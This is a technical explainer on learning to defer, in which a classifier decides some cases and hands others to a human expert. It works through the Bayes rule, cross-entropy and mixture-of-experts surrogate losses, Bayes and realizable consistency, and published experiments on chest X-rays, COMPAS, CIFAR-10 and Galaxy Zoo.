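# Learning to defer as cost-sensitive classification with a cross-entropy loss

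## When should a classifier hand the decision to a person?

Learning to defer is the machine learning problem of training a system to label some cases itself and pass the others to a human expert, whose answer then stands. The system consists of a classifier that predicts a label and a deferral rule that determines who decides. Online platforms already do roughly this when an algorithm filters out easily recognised abusive posts and human moderators screen the rest. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel named the problem in *Predict Responsibly* (2017, published version 2018). Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) gave the first loss function for it that handles any number of classes and is Bayes-consistent, which means that minimising it over all possible functions leads to the best possible decisions.

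### Two readers for one X-ray

*Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of detecting pneumonia on a chest X-ray. The input $x$ is the image. The label $y$ records whether the patient has pneumonia, and it might come from a consensus of three or more radiologists. The expert's answer $m$ comes from a different radiologist. Both $y$ and $m$ are then human judgements, and the expert counts as right when $m$ agrees with the consensus.

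The expert may also have information that the model lacks. A radiologist usually knows why the treating doctor ordered the scan, and has the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested the effect of this information in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. Access to the clinical history improved their diagnoses, but access to an AI system's predictions did not on average, even though the predictions were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading of the same image. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone, as deferral assumes. That conclusion depends on the radiologists continuing to make these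 errors. If they combined the predictions with their own judgement correctly, many more patients would do best with a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction.

Now let there be $K$ classes. The classifier $h$ assigns one of them to each input. The deferral rule $r$ takes the value 0 where the classifier decides and 1 where the expert does. The system loss is the probability that whoever decides is wrong:

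$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y]\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)=0]+\mathbf{1}[m\neq y]\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)=1]\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and the expectation averages over cases and over the expert's answers. Suppose the classifier takes 700 of 1,000 X-rays and errs on 35 of them, while the expert takes the other 300 and errs on 30. The system loss is 65 in 1,000, or 0.065. The coverage, the share of cases that the classifier decides itself, is 0.7. The system loss does not include mistakes that the classifier would have made on the 300 deferred images, so a classifier can be poor on a whole group of patients without adding to the loss, as long as the expert handles that group. Mozannar and Sontag also allow different mistakes to have different costs, but here every mistake costs one.

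Each training example is a triple $(x, y, m)$ that includes the expert's answer $m$ but not the side information the expert relied on, so the deferral rule can use only $x$.

### The best possible rule

Two quantities settle who should decide. The class probability $\eta_y(x)$ is the probability that the true label is $y$, given the input $x$. The expert accuracy $q(x)$ is the probability that the expert is right, given the same input:

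$$\eta_y(x)=\Pr(\text{label}=y\mid x),\qquad q(x)=\Pr(m=y\mid x)$$

The expert accuracy $q(x)$ is an average over everything the expert knows and the model does not. For example, a radiologist might be right about a given image 70% of the time when the patient's history is informative and 50% of the time when it is not. If the two cases are equally common, $q(x)=0.6$. A rule that uses only the image cannot distinguish these patients, so it uses 0.6 for all of them.

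If someone knew these probabilities, the best decision at each input would follow from a short argument, which Mozannar and Sontag give in their appendix. The system loss is an average over inputs, and as long as $h$ and $r$ may be any functions whatever, the choice made at one input places no limit on the choice made at another. It is therefore enough to find the cheapest action at each $x$ separately. There are $K+1$ actions. Predicting class $k$ fails with probability $1-\eta_k(x)$, so the best prediction is the likeliest class. Deferring fails with probability $1-q(x)$. Deferral is at least as good as the best prediction when $1-q(x)\le 1-\max_y\eta_y(x)$, and rearranging this gives the Bayes rule:

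$$h^B(x)=\arg\max_y\,\eta_y(x),\qquad r^B(x)=1\ \text{ exactly when }\ q(x)\ \ge\ \max_y\eta_y(x)$$

A tie goes to the expert. This is a convention, since both actions then have the same error.

Two inputs with three classes each will serve as running examples.

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities $\eta$ | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Expert accuracy $q$ | 0.6 | 0.8 |
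| Error if the classifier predicts class 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Error if the expert decides | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Bayes rule | defer | predict |

The system should defer on A, where the expert's accuracy of 0.6 exceeds the classifier's 0.5, and predict on B, where the classifier's 0.9 exceeds the expert's 0.8. The expert is more accurate on B than on A, so a policy of sending the expert the cases they handle best would make the wrong decision on both. If A and B are equally common, that policy errs 35% of the time, compared with 30% for either the classifier or the expert alone and 25% for the Bayes rule.

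The classifier's own uncertainty is not a sufficient guide either, because the right decision also depends on the person's accuracy. Madras and colleagues describe a model that detects melanoma but is poor at detecting the non-pigmented kind. If the doctor is even worse at non-pigmented melanoma, the model should decide those cases itself rather than defer, despite its uncertainty. Similarly, if $q$ drops from 0.6 to 0.4 on input A, the right decision changes from deferring to predicting, even though the class probabilities stay the same. Older work on rejection learning, in which a classifier may abstain for a fixed penalty, has no equivalent of $q$.

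### Why a learner cannot minimise the error count directly

In practice nobody knows $\eta$ or $q$. A learner has a finite list of triples and a model with adjustable weights, often a neural network. The usual training method is gradient descent, which computes how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Gradient descent cannot minimize an error count directly. Suppose a network assigns a score of 1.9 to the right class and 2.0 to a wrong one. The classifier errs, and it still errs if a small change in the weights raises the 1.9 to 1.91. The error count is unchanged, so its derivative is zero. The count changes only where the two scores cross, and it has no derivative there. Grosse uses the chain rule in *CSC321 Lecture 4* to show that because the derivative of the error with respect to the score is zero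 wherever it exists, the derivative with respect to each weight is also zero, and the update leaves the weights unchanged. The system loss has this problem in two places, because the deferral rule is also a step function.

Mozannar and colleagues studied two-class problems in which the classifier and the deferral rule are both linear, meaning that each divides the input space with a single flat boundary. They proved that even when some such pair makes no errors, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably find a pair whose error rate is below one half by any fixed margin, unless the complexity classes NP and RP are equal, which few theorists expect. Without deferral, linear programming can find an error-free linear classifier in polynomial time when one exists. Mozannar and colleagues also wrote the deferral problem as a mixed-integer linear program, which minimises the training error exactly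 but is practical only for data sets of moderate size.

Learners therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function of the scores that replaces the error count and that gradient descent can lower. Whether a low surrogate loss also means a low system loss depends on the surrogate, and most of the theory of deferral is about this relationship.

### Softmax and cross-entropy

For ordinary classification the standard surrogate is cross-entropy. The network produces one real-valued score $g_k(x)$ for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

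$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{g_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{g_j(x)}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The class with the highest score also has the highest $p_k$, and the classifier predicts that class. The cross-entropy loss on an example with label $y$ is $-\log p_y(x)$, with the natural logarithm. Here it is 0.41 if the true label is class 1 and 2.41 if it is class 3.

The derivative of this loss with respect to the score $g_k$ is $p_k-\mathbf{1}[k=y]$. If class 3 is the true label, the three derivatives are 0.665, 0.245 and −0.910, so a gradient step lowers the first two scores and raises the third. The gradient on a single example is never zero, because $p_y$ is below 1 for any finite scores.

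With unlimited data and no restriction on the functions that the network can represent, minimising cross-entropy makes the softmax equal to the class probabilities. To see this, fix an input $x$. Class $k$ occurs there with probability $\eta_k$, so the expected loss is $-\sum_k\eta_k\log p_k$. Subtract from it the value that the same expression takes at $p=\eta$, and suppose for simplicity that every $\eta_k$ is positive:

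$$-\sum_k\eta_k\log p_k+\sum_k\eta_k\log\eta_k=-\sum_k\eta_k\log\frac{p_k}{\eta_k}\ \ge\ -\sum_k\eta_k\left(\frac{p_k}{\eta_k}-1\right)=1-\sum_k p_k=0$$

The inequality holds because $\log t\le t-1$ for every positive $t$, with equality only at $t=1$. Any $p$ that differs from $\eta$ therefore has a strictly higher expected loss. (If some class has probability zero, the softmax approaches $\eta$ without quite reaching it.)

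On input A, the lowest expected loss is 1.03, at $p=(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$. An overconfident output of $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$ has an expected loss of 1.26. Both outputs predict class 1 and have an error rate of one half, so counting errors would not distinguish them.

Cross-entropy thus gives one half of the Bayes rule, the most likely class. It does not include the expert's answer $m$, so it gives no estimate of $q$ and no reason to defer A to the expert. A deferral loss has to include $m$. The 2018 objective averages the classifier's loss and the expert's, weighted by the probability of deferral, while the 2020 loss adds a softmax output $\bot$ for deferring to the expert.

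### Two notions of consistency

A surrogate is *Bayes-consistent* if minimising it over all functions yields the Bayes rule. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, define this in terms of limits. For every distribution of cases, whenever a sequence of functions brings the expected surrogate loss towards its lowest possible value, the system loss must also approach its lowest possible value.

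A surrogate is *realizable-consistent* for a limited class of models, such as all linear scoring functions, if minimising it within the class gives zero system loss whenever some model in the class attains zero system loss. Zero system loss is possible only if, at every input that can occur, either the classifier or the expert is certain to be right. A distribution that includes input A cannot meet this requirement, because even the Bayes rule errs there 40% of the time.

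Neither property implies the other. Bayes-consistency holds for all distributions, but only when the learner can choose among all functions. If a limited class excludes the Bayes rule, Bayes-consistency guarantees nothing about which function in the class will minimise the surrogate. Realizable consistency applies within a limited class, but only to distributions on which some function in the class makes no errors. Mao, Mohri and Zhong point out that it would not imply Bayes-consistency even if the class contained all functions, since most distributions make some errors unavoidable.

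Long and Servedio (2013), in *Consistency versus Realizable H-Consistency for Multiclass Classification*, introduced realizable consistency for ordinary classification, without an expert, and showed that a loss can have either this property or Bayes consistency without the other. They drew points from a 100-dimensional ball and labelled them by a linear rule with ten classes, so an error-free linear classifier existed. They then trained linear classifiers on 10,000 examples with two losses. Classifiers trained with a Bayes-consistent loss, which generalises the one used by LogitBoost, reached an average test accuracy of 87.5% over five runs. Those trained with Crammer and Singer's loss, which is not Bayes-consistent, reached 94.4%. More data would not always close such a gap, because Long and Servedio also constructed an eight-class problem in the plane that a linear classifier can solve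 perfectly, and proved that the linear functions which minimise the LogitBoost-type loss misclassify at least a fifth of the cases.

The Crammer–Singer loss is $\max\{0,\,1-g_y+\max_{j\neq y}g_j\}$, which is zero only when the true class leads every other class by at least 1. It is never smaller than the error count. If an error-free linear classifier exists, multiplying its scores by a large constant drives the loss towards zero, so any linear classifier that comes close to minimising the loss must have almost no errors, which makes the loss realizable-consistent. Input A shows how it can fail when errors are unavoidable. With equal scores for all three classes, the loss is 1 whatever the label, and no other scores have a lower expected loss on this input. Raising the score of class 3 by a tiny amount $d$ increases the expected loss to $1+0.6d$, which gets arbitrarily close to the minimum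 as $d$ shrinks. But the classifier now predicts class 3 and is wrong 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the best prediction.

Deferral losses also differ in which kind of consistency they have. Mozannar and Sontag proved that a multiclass version of the 2018 objective is not Bayes-consistent but is realizable-consistent for model classes whose scores can be scaled up freely. Their own loss is Bayes-consistent, but Mozannar and colleagues later showed that it is not realizable-consistent. Mao, Mohri and Zhong proved that some deferral losses have both properties.

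Opinions differ on how much weight Bayes-consistency and realizable consistency each deserve. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) treats Bayes-consistency as a necessary property of any surrogate. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) wrote that it was not clear which of the two would matter more in practice, but took their experiments as a hint in favour of Bayes-consistency. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, objects that Bayes-consistency is a guarantee only in the limit, and that because convergence can be arbitrarily slow, a learner that stops near the minimum, as every real one does, has no guarantee about its system loss. Realizable consistency is closer to practice because it concerns the models people actually train, but it assumes a system without errors, which will seldom exist for chest X-rays.

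## The mixture-of-experts objective of 2018 and its multiclass form

A mixture of experts combines several predictors through a gate, a function of the input that sets each predictor's weight. Usually all the predictors are networks trained together with the gate. Madras and colleagues used this design for deferral, with the classifier and the human expert as the two predictors, so training can adjust only the classifier and the gate.

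### A gate between two losses

The 2018 objective is for two classes. Let $p_y$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the true label, and $e_y$ the probability that the expert gives to it. The gate probability $\pi(x)$ is the probability that the system defers on input $x$. The loss on one example is

$$L(x,y)=-(1-\pi(x))\log p_y-\pi(x)\log e_y$$

The formula comes from maximum likelihood. Let $s$ be 1 if the system defers and 0 if it predicts. The system then assigns probability $p_y^{\,1-s}\,e_y^{\,s}$ to the true label, and the negative logarithm of this probability is $-(1-s)\log p_y-s\log e_y$. If $s$ equals 1 with probability $\pi$, averaging over $s$ gives the loss above.

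Suppose the classifier gives the true label a probability of 0.7, the expert gives it 0.9, and the gate $\pi$ is 0.25. The two log losses are 0.357 and 0.105, and the objective is $0.75\times0.357+0.25\times0.105=0.294$. If a network computes the gate as the sigmoid of a score, the objective's derivative with respect to that score is $\pi(1-\pi)$ times the difference between the expert's loss and the classifier's, which is $0.25\times0.75\times(0.105-0.357)=-0.047$. A gradient step therefore raises the gate, because the expert has the lower loss. The classifier's own gradient is the usual cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $1-\pi$, so the classifier receives little training on cases that the gate mostly defers and can specialise in the others.

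Madras and colleagues proved that this objective reduces to rejection learning with a fixed penalty if the expert's loss is the same on every case, as it is when the expert is always right.

The averaged loss is already smooth, but the paper describes training by sampling: for each example the program draws $s$ as 0 or 1 with probability $\pi$. Like an error count, the draw gives no useful gradient. The Concrete relaxation gets round this by replacing the draw with a number between 0 and 1:

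$$s=\operatorname{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\left[\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}+\log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right)$$

Here $u$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the temperature $\tau$ is a positive constant. With $\pi=0.6$, $u=0.5$ and $\tau=0.5$, $s$ is 0.69. Raising $\pi$ to 0.61 raises $s$ to 0.71, so $s$ has a gradient with respect to $\pi$. As $\tau$ shrinks towards zero, $s$ approaches 1 with probability $\pi$ and 0 otherwise. Mozannar and Sontag found that the published code skips the sampling and puts $\pi$ itself into the loss.

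The gate takes both $x$ and the classifier's output as inputs. Gradients can therefore also reach the classifier through the gate, and change its predictions only to alter the gate's output. Madras and colleagues note that blocking these gradients can help, because the classifier then remains a good predictor on its own. Mozannar and Sontag describe a more complete separation, in which the classifier trains on plain cross-entropy alongside the gate and does not adapt to the expert, even though this adaptation is the main reason for training the two together.

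After training, the system defers wherever $\pi$ exceeds 0.5. Madras and colleagues also tried a simpler version without a learned gate. They trained an ordinary classifier, searched at random for two cut-offs on its output, and deferred every case whose output fell between them. This version can adjust to how good the expert is overall, but not to how the expert's performance varies across inputs, because its deferral rule depends only on the classifier's output.

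### Fairness and the simulated experts

Fairness was a main aim of the 2018 paper, subtitled *Improving Fairness and Accuracy by Learning to Defer*. Its objective has an optional term that penalises unequal error rates between two groups of people. The term is the average of the absolute difference between the groups' false positive rates and the absolute difference between their false negative rates. If the false positive rates were 40% and 25% and the false negative rates 30% and 35%, the term would be $(0.15+0.05)/2=0.10$. Training uses probabilities in place of hard decisions so that the term has a gradient.

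The penalty applies to the whole system's output, including the expert's decisions. If the expert treats one group worse, the gate can lower the penalty by deferring fewer members of that group.

Madras and colleagues had no suitable records of human decisions, so they simulated the expert with a second neural network that received a piece of information hidden from the classifier. They used two real data sets: COMPAS, a set of criminal defendants' records published by the news organisation ProPublica, and Heritage Health, a set of patient records.

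| | COMPAS | Heritage Health |
|---|---|---|
| Label | whether the defendant reoffends | whether the Charlson index, a measure of other illnesses, is above zero |
| Groups for the fairness term | Black, non-Black | over 70, under 70 |
| Training and test cases | 7,718 and 3,309 | 46,769 and 20,044 |
| Information only the expert has | whether the defendant reoffended violently | the patient's primary condition group |
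| Classifier's error alone | 29% | 21% |
| Simulated expert's error alone | 24% | 16% |

On COMPAS, the extra information reveals the label of every defendant who reoffended violently and adds much less about the rest. This simulates a judge who knows something decisive about some of the defendants.

With this expert, the deferring systems reached better combinations of accuracy and fairness than rejection learning did. Most of the gain was in fairness, since the expert was already accurate. A second expert was strongly biased because it was trained with a weight of −0.1 on the fairness term, which rewarded unequal error rates. The deferring systems deferred less often to this expert, and at different rates for the two groups, while rejection learning did not adjust to the expert's bias.

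Madras and colleagues made the third expert inconsistent by flipping 30% of its simulated answers for one subgroup, people below the mean age on COMPAS and men on Heritage Health. If the COMPAS expert's error in that subgroup had been the average 24%, the flips would have raised it to about 40%, compared with the classifier's 29%. The expert was less accurate overall than the classifier, but the best deferring systems were more accurate than either alone because they deferred more on the subgroup where the expert was reliable. They were also more accurate than rejection learning at every deferral rate, and the most accurate ones had the highest accuracy on their worst subgroup.

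The results for the inconsistent expert come from the gate trained by gradient descent. For accurate experts, the paper instead reports the cut-off version, which did about as well. The inconsistent expert is therefore the main evidence for the gated loss itself, but it was an easy case because the expert's reliability depended on age or sex, which were given directly in the gate's input. Another limitation is that the baseline was rejection learning, which ignores the expert, rather than a method that estimates the expert's accuracy separately.

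### Several classes, and an expert who gives only an answer

Most data sets record the expert's answer $m$ without a probability. The log loss of a bare answer is zero when the answer is right and infinite when it is wrong, so the 2018 objective cannot use it as it stands. In the multiclass version that Mozannar and Sontag analysed, the expert's term is simply 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one:

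$$L_{\mathrm{mix}}=-(1-\pi(x))\log p_y(x)+\pi(x)\,\mathbf{1}[m\neq y]$$

The probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$ are a softmax over the $K$ classes, and the gate is a separate softmax over two scores, $r_0$ for predicting and $r_1$ for deferring. The system defers when $r_1 > r_0$, or equivalently when $\pi > 1/2$.

The two terms have different scales. A classifier that gives the true label a probability of 0.3 has a loss of 1.20, which is more than the loss of an expert who is certain to be wrong. The classifier's prediction is still correct if every other class has a lower probability.

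### Entropy in place of error

This mismatch of scales makes $L_{\mathrm{mix}}$ inconsistent. To see why, fix an input $x$ and average over the label and the expert's answer. The expected loss is

$$-(1-\pi)\sum_k\eta_k\log p_k+\pi(1-q)$$

Whatever the value of the gate, as long as it is below 1, the best choice of $p$ is $\eta$, by the same argument as for ordinary cross-entropy. The sum then equals the entropy of the class probabilities, $H(\eta)=-\sum_k\eta_k\log\eta_k$, and the expected loss becomes

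$$(1-\pi)\,H(\eta)+\pi\,(1-q)$$

This is linear in $\pi$, so its lowest value lies at one end. If $H(\eta)$ is larger than $1-q$, the loss falls as $\pi$ approaches 1 and the system defers. If $H(\eta)$ is smaller, the loss falls as $\pi$ approaches 0 and the classifier decides. Minimizing $L_{\mathrm{mix}}$ therefore means comparing $1-q$ with the entropy $H(\eta)$, whereas the Bayes rule compares it with the classifier's error, $1-\max_y\eta_y$.

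| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's error, $1-\max_y\eta_y$ | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Entropy $H(\eta)$, in nats | 1.030 | 0.394 |
| Expert's error, $1-q$ | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Bayes rule | defer | predict |
| Optimum of $L_{\mathrm{mix}}$ | defer | defer |

On input B the entropy is 0.394 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). This exceeds the expert's error of 0.2, so the system defers, which raises its error from 0.1 to 0.2. Since it also defers on A, it does no better on the two inputs than the expert alone. More data would not help, because the calculation already assumes that the learner has the exact probabilities.

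The mistake always goes in one direction. No class is likelier than the likeliest one, so $-\log\eta_k\ge-\log\max_y\eta_y$ for every $k$. Averaging over the classes, and then using $\log t\le t-1$, gives

$$H(\eta)\ \ge\ -\log\max_y\eta_y\ \ge\ 1-\max_y\eta_y$$

On input B the three quantities are 0.394, 0.105 and 0.1. The entropy in nats is thus never below the classifier's error, so the optimum of $L_{\mathrm{mix}}$ defers wherever the Bayes rule does, apart from ties that don't affect the error. Its only possible mistake is to defer when the classifier should have decided.

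This objective can make the system defer to an expert who is much less accurate than the classifier. With the class probabilities of input B, the classifier is right 90% of the time, but the system defers to any expert whose accuracy is above 61%. With the class probabilities of input A, the entropy is above 1. An expert's error can't exceed 1, so the system would defer even to an expert who is always wrong.

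Multiplying the classifier's term by a constant would not fix this, because A and B require incompatible constants. With the class probabilities of A, deferring to an expert who is barely more than 50% accurate requires a factor of about $0.5/1.03=0.49$ or more. With those of B, keeping the case from an expert who is barely less than 90% accurate requires a factor of about $0.1/0.394=0.25$ or less. Mozannar and Sontag add that more information about the expert would not make the loss consistent either. Replacing the classifier's log loss with its error count would make it consistent, but the classifier's part would then have no useful gradient.

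The original two-class objective uses log loss for both the classifier and the expert, which puts them on the same scale, but the one with the lower log loss may still make more errors. Suppose two classes have true probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the classifier predicts these correctly. Its expected log loss is 0.50. An expert who is right 90% of the time but always claims to be 99.9% sure has an expected log loss of 0.69. The gate would favour the classifier, even though it errs twice as often. The 2018 objective can therefore defer too seldom when the expert is overconfident.

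### When some system makes no errors

$L_{\mathrm{mix}}$ does better on problems that a model in the class can solve perfectly. It is realizable-consistent for classes closed under scaling, in which multiplying a model's scores by any constant gives another model in the class. Linear models and the usual neural networks, whose last layer is linear, have this property.

The first step of Mozannar and Sontag's proof bounds the error count. Suppose the system errs on an example. If the classifier decided, then $\pi$ is at most one half, and $p_y$ is also at most one half because some other class has at least as high a probability. The loss is then at least $\tfrac12\log2=0.35$. If the expert decided, $\pi$ is at least one half and the loss is at least 0.5. The error count is therefore never more than three times $L_{\mathrm{mix}}$. (Mozannar and Sontag use a factor of two, which holds for logarithms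 to base 2.)

If a classifier and a gate in the class together make no errors, the expected loss can be brought as close to zero as one likes by multiplying all their scores by a large enough number $u$. Where the classifier decides, it is right, so as $u$ grows, $p_y$ approaches 1, $\pi$ approaches 0, and both terms approach zero. Where the expert decides, the expert is right, so the second term is zero for any $u$. The classifier may be wrong there, and its log loss may grow in proportion to $u$, but the weight $1-\pi$ shrinks exponentially, so the first term still approaches zero. For example, if the classifier's scores and the gate's scores each differ by 1 before scaling, then at $u=10$ the log loss is about 10 and the weight about 0.000045, so their product is under 0.0005.

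Therefore, any model whose expected loss is within $\delta$ of the minimum has a system loss of at most $3\delta$. Input B is not a counterexample, because every system must make some errors on it.

The guarantee concerns models near the minimum, which gradient descent may not find. $L_{\mathrm{mix}}$ is convex in the class scores when the gate is fixed, but not jointly convex in the class and gate scores. Even with the classifier fixed, the loss on an example is an S-shaped function of the gate score, nearly flat at both ends, so a gate that has moved far to the wrong side receives almost no gradient. Some difficulty of this kind is unavoidable for linear models. Mozannar and colleagues point out that convex losses can be minimised efficiently, so a jointly convex loss that provably solved every error-free linear problem would contradict their hardness result.

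### What happened on CIFAR-10

Mozannar and Sontag tested their own implementation of the 2018 loss on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A simulated expert was always right on the first $k$ classes and guessed at random among all ten on the rest. Because this expert supplies no probabilities, the implementation used a loss of almost zero for a right answer and $\log 10=2.30$, the log loss of a uniform guess over ten classes, for a wrong one. The table compares the accuracy of the whole system, in per cent, under this loss and the 2020 deferral loss.

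| Classes the expert knows ($k$) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture loss | 90.40 | 90.40 | 90.40 | 90.40 | 94.48 | 95.09 |
| Deferral loss | 90.41 | 91.47 | 93.40 | 96.49 | 97.30 | 97.70 |

For every $k$ up to 7, the system trained with the mixture loss almost never deferred, so its accuracy stayed at 90.40% regardless of how much the expert knew.

Mozannar and Sontag took this result as a hint in favour of Bayes-consistency, but their explanation of the failure suggests a different cause. As training continues, the classifier's loss on the training images falls to zero while the expert's loss stays the same, so the gate learns to rely on the classifier.

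This is overfitting. After 200 passes through the data, the network fitted the training images perfectly but still misclassified nearly a tenth of the test images, so the gate had learned from losses that greatly understated the classifier's error on new images. The timing fits as well, since with $k=8$ and $k=9$ the system deferred at first but by the end of training had stopped deferring there too. The accuracies in the table for these two values come from about halfway through training, when the classifier was deciding 46% and 40% of the cases.

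The inconsistency of $L_{\mathrm{mix}}$ cannot be the cause, since it leads to too much deferral. That result does not automatically apply to the implementation, which penalized the expert's errors differently, but a direct check leads to the same conclusion. When an image certainly belongs to one of the first $k$ classes, the expert's loss is practically zero. With unlimited data, the optimal solution would defer the image if there were any doubt about which one, and if there were no doubt, the classifier would also be right. The system would make no errors on those classes in either case.

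The gradient may explain why the gate moved so far. Its size depends on the difference between the two losses. On training images from the first $k$ classes, both losses end up near zero, so almost nothing pushes the gate towards deferring. On the remaining images, the expert's loss is 2.30 nine times out of ten, which pushes the gate strongly towards the classifier. Fewer images push this way as $k$ grows, which may be why some deferral survived for a time at $k=8$ and $k=9$. Mozannar and Sontag suggest training the classifier and the gate on separate data, a natural remedy for overfitting, but they did not test it. The experiment shows that the 2018 loss can fail badly with a network that memorises its training set, but it is poor evidence on whether Bayes-consistency matters in practice.

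The mixture loss did better in another experiment by Mozannar and Sontag, who ran 200 trials with linear models on randomly generated data from two subpopulations, one of which the expert handled well. It scored 2.0 percentage points below a reweighted form of the deferral loss and about four points above a baseline that trained separate models of the label and of the expert's accuracy.

In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues compared seven methods on twelve tasks. On artificial data that a linear system can solve without error, the mixture loss had the highest accuracy, 99.2%, while the deferral loss reached 89.1%. This result agrees with the proof of realizable consistency, but it seems to conflict with the paper's statement that all earlier approaches fail in this setting. On most of the other tasks, the mixture loss ranked last or next to last.

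Its worst result was 55.0%, on CIFAR-10 with a small network and an expert who knew five of the ten classes. Such an expert would score 55% alone, by classifying every image from the five known classes correctly and guessing a tenth of the others. The system had therefore probably deferred almost everything, the opposite of what happened in 2020. The form of $L_{\mathrm{mix}}$ plausibly explains this. An untrained classifier with ten classes has a log loss of about 2.30, while this expert's average error is only 0.45, so the gate moves towards the expert at once. The classifier's gradient then shrinks with $1-\pi$ before the classifier has learned much. A classifier trained independently of the gate, as Mozannar and Sontag described the 2018 method, would not get stuck like this.

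### Blending the predictions before taking the loss

Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, also began with a gate-weighted sum of two losses, plus a penalty $c$ for each question to the human. They found that this objective often made training unstable. They suggested that the predictions and the gate may vary sharply between neighbouring inputs, so the training signal changes quickly. They gave no figures for this comparison.

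They replaced the sum with the loss of a single blended prediction. With cross-entropy and a human who gives a bare answer, it is

$$L_{\mathrm{blend}}=-\log\Big((1-\pi(x))\,p_y(x)+\pi(x)\,\mathbf{1}[m=y]\Big)+c\,\pi(x)$$

The weighted average is now inside the logarithm, which removes the infinite losses. For example, if $p_y$ and $\pi$ are both 0.5 and $c$ is zero, the loss is 0.29 when the human is right and 1.39 when the human is wrong. Because the logarithm is concave, the blended loss is never larger than the weighted sum of the two log losses.

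In concurrent work, Wilder and colleagues first tried the mixture-of-experts loss of 2018 but gave it up. Mozannar and Sontag's description of the work as using that loss is accurate only for that first version.

The system must either request the human's answer or not, so Wilder and colleagues needed a rule for turning $\pi$ into a decision. They ask the human when $\pi>(1-\pi)\max_k p_k$, that is, when the human's answer has a larger share of the blend than the classifier contributes to any class. A plain threshold at one half would ignore the classifier's uncertainty. With $\pi=0.4$, for example, the system consults the human if the classifier's highest probability is 0.5 but not if it is 0.9.

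The surrogate that Mozannar and colleagues proposed in 2023 is twice this loss, without the charge $c$. They compute the gate and the class probabilities from one softmax over $K+1$ outputs and defer when $\bot$ has the highest score, which is equivalent to Wilder and colleagues' rule. They proved that the loss is realizable-consistent. Mao, Mohri and Zhong later concluded that it is also Bayes-consistent when the expert's answer is a fixed function of the input.

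Human experts do not fit that setting when they have side information, because the same $x$ can then lead to different answers. A small example shows that the blended loss can miss the Bayes rule in such cases. Let two labels be equally likely, and let the expert be right 60% of the time whichever label is true. By symmetry the best classifier output is $(0.5,0.5)$, and with $c=0$ the expected loss is

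$$-0.6\log\frac{1+\pi}{2}-0.4\log\frac{1-\pi}{2}$$

The two fractions sum to one, so this is a cross-entropy, and it is lowest when they equal 0.6 and 0.4. That gives $\pi=0.2$. The classifier's share for each label is $0.8\times0.5=0.4$, which is more than 0.2, so the classifier decides and errs 50% of the time instead of the expert's 40%. On this input the system would defer only to an expert who is more than two thirds accurate. $L_{\mathrm{mix}}$ would defer correctly here, since the entropy of 0.69 exceeds the expert's error of 0.4.

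*Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2021) extended blending to several experts. Its system weights the classifier and each expert according to the input, and applies a log loss to the weighted combination plus a separate loss to the classifier. Two variants keep the fairness aim of the 2018 work and are designed to improve error rates across all protected groups. On offensive-language data, these variants reduced the disparity between dialect groups.

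Wilder and colleagues tested their method on human answers from two datasets. In Galaxy Zoo, volunteers sort images of galaxies into five classes. The human answer came from one volunteer and the true label from the consensus of more than 30. In CAMELYON16, pathologists look for breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. The human answer came from a panel working under time pressure and the true label from a pathologist with unlimited time. They compared joint training with a pipeline that first trained the classifier alone and then the rule for consulting the human. They scored both by the error rate plus the cost of consulting the human.

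On Galaxy Zoo, joint training with the blended loss lowered this total by 10–15% for one-layer models and 29% for two-layer models. On CAMELYON16, it lowered the total by up to 20% for one-layer models but did not help two-layer models with 50 hidden units. When Wilder and colleagues cut the hidden units to 20, the reduction was up to 15%, and when they weighted a missed cancer twice as heavily as a false alarm, the larger models improved by up to 10%. The benefit was greatest where the classifier could not do well on every case and had to concentrate on some. The CAMELYON16 figures come from only 127 images.

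## From deferral to cost-sensitive classification

The multiclass mixture loss goes wrong because it weighs a classifier's log loss against an expert's error count, which is on a different scale. Mozannar and Sontag instead gave every action, including deferral, a cost in the same units. This makes learning to defer a case of cost-sensitive classification, an older problem in which some choices have higher costs than others.

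### Deferral as one more action

Wang, Kallus and Sun (2024) define cost-sensitive classification in *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning*. Each example consists of an input $x$ and a cost vector $c$, which lists the cost of every available action on that example. The learner uses a sample of these pairs to choose a rule $a(x)$, which picks one action for each new input from $x$ alone, without access to its cost vector. The rule's average cost, $\mathbb{E}[c(a(x))]$, measures its quality.

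For deferral there are $K+1$ actions: predict one of the $K$ classes, or hand the case to the expert, written $\bot$. Their costs are

$$c(i)=\mathbf{1}[i\neq y]\ \text{ for each class } i,\qquad c(\bot)=\mathbf{1}[m\neq y]$$

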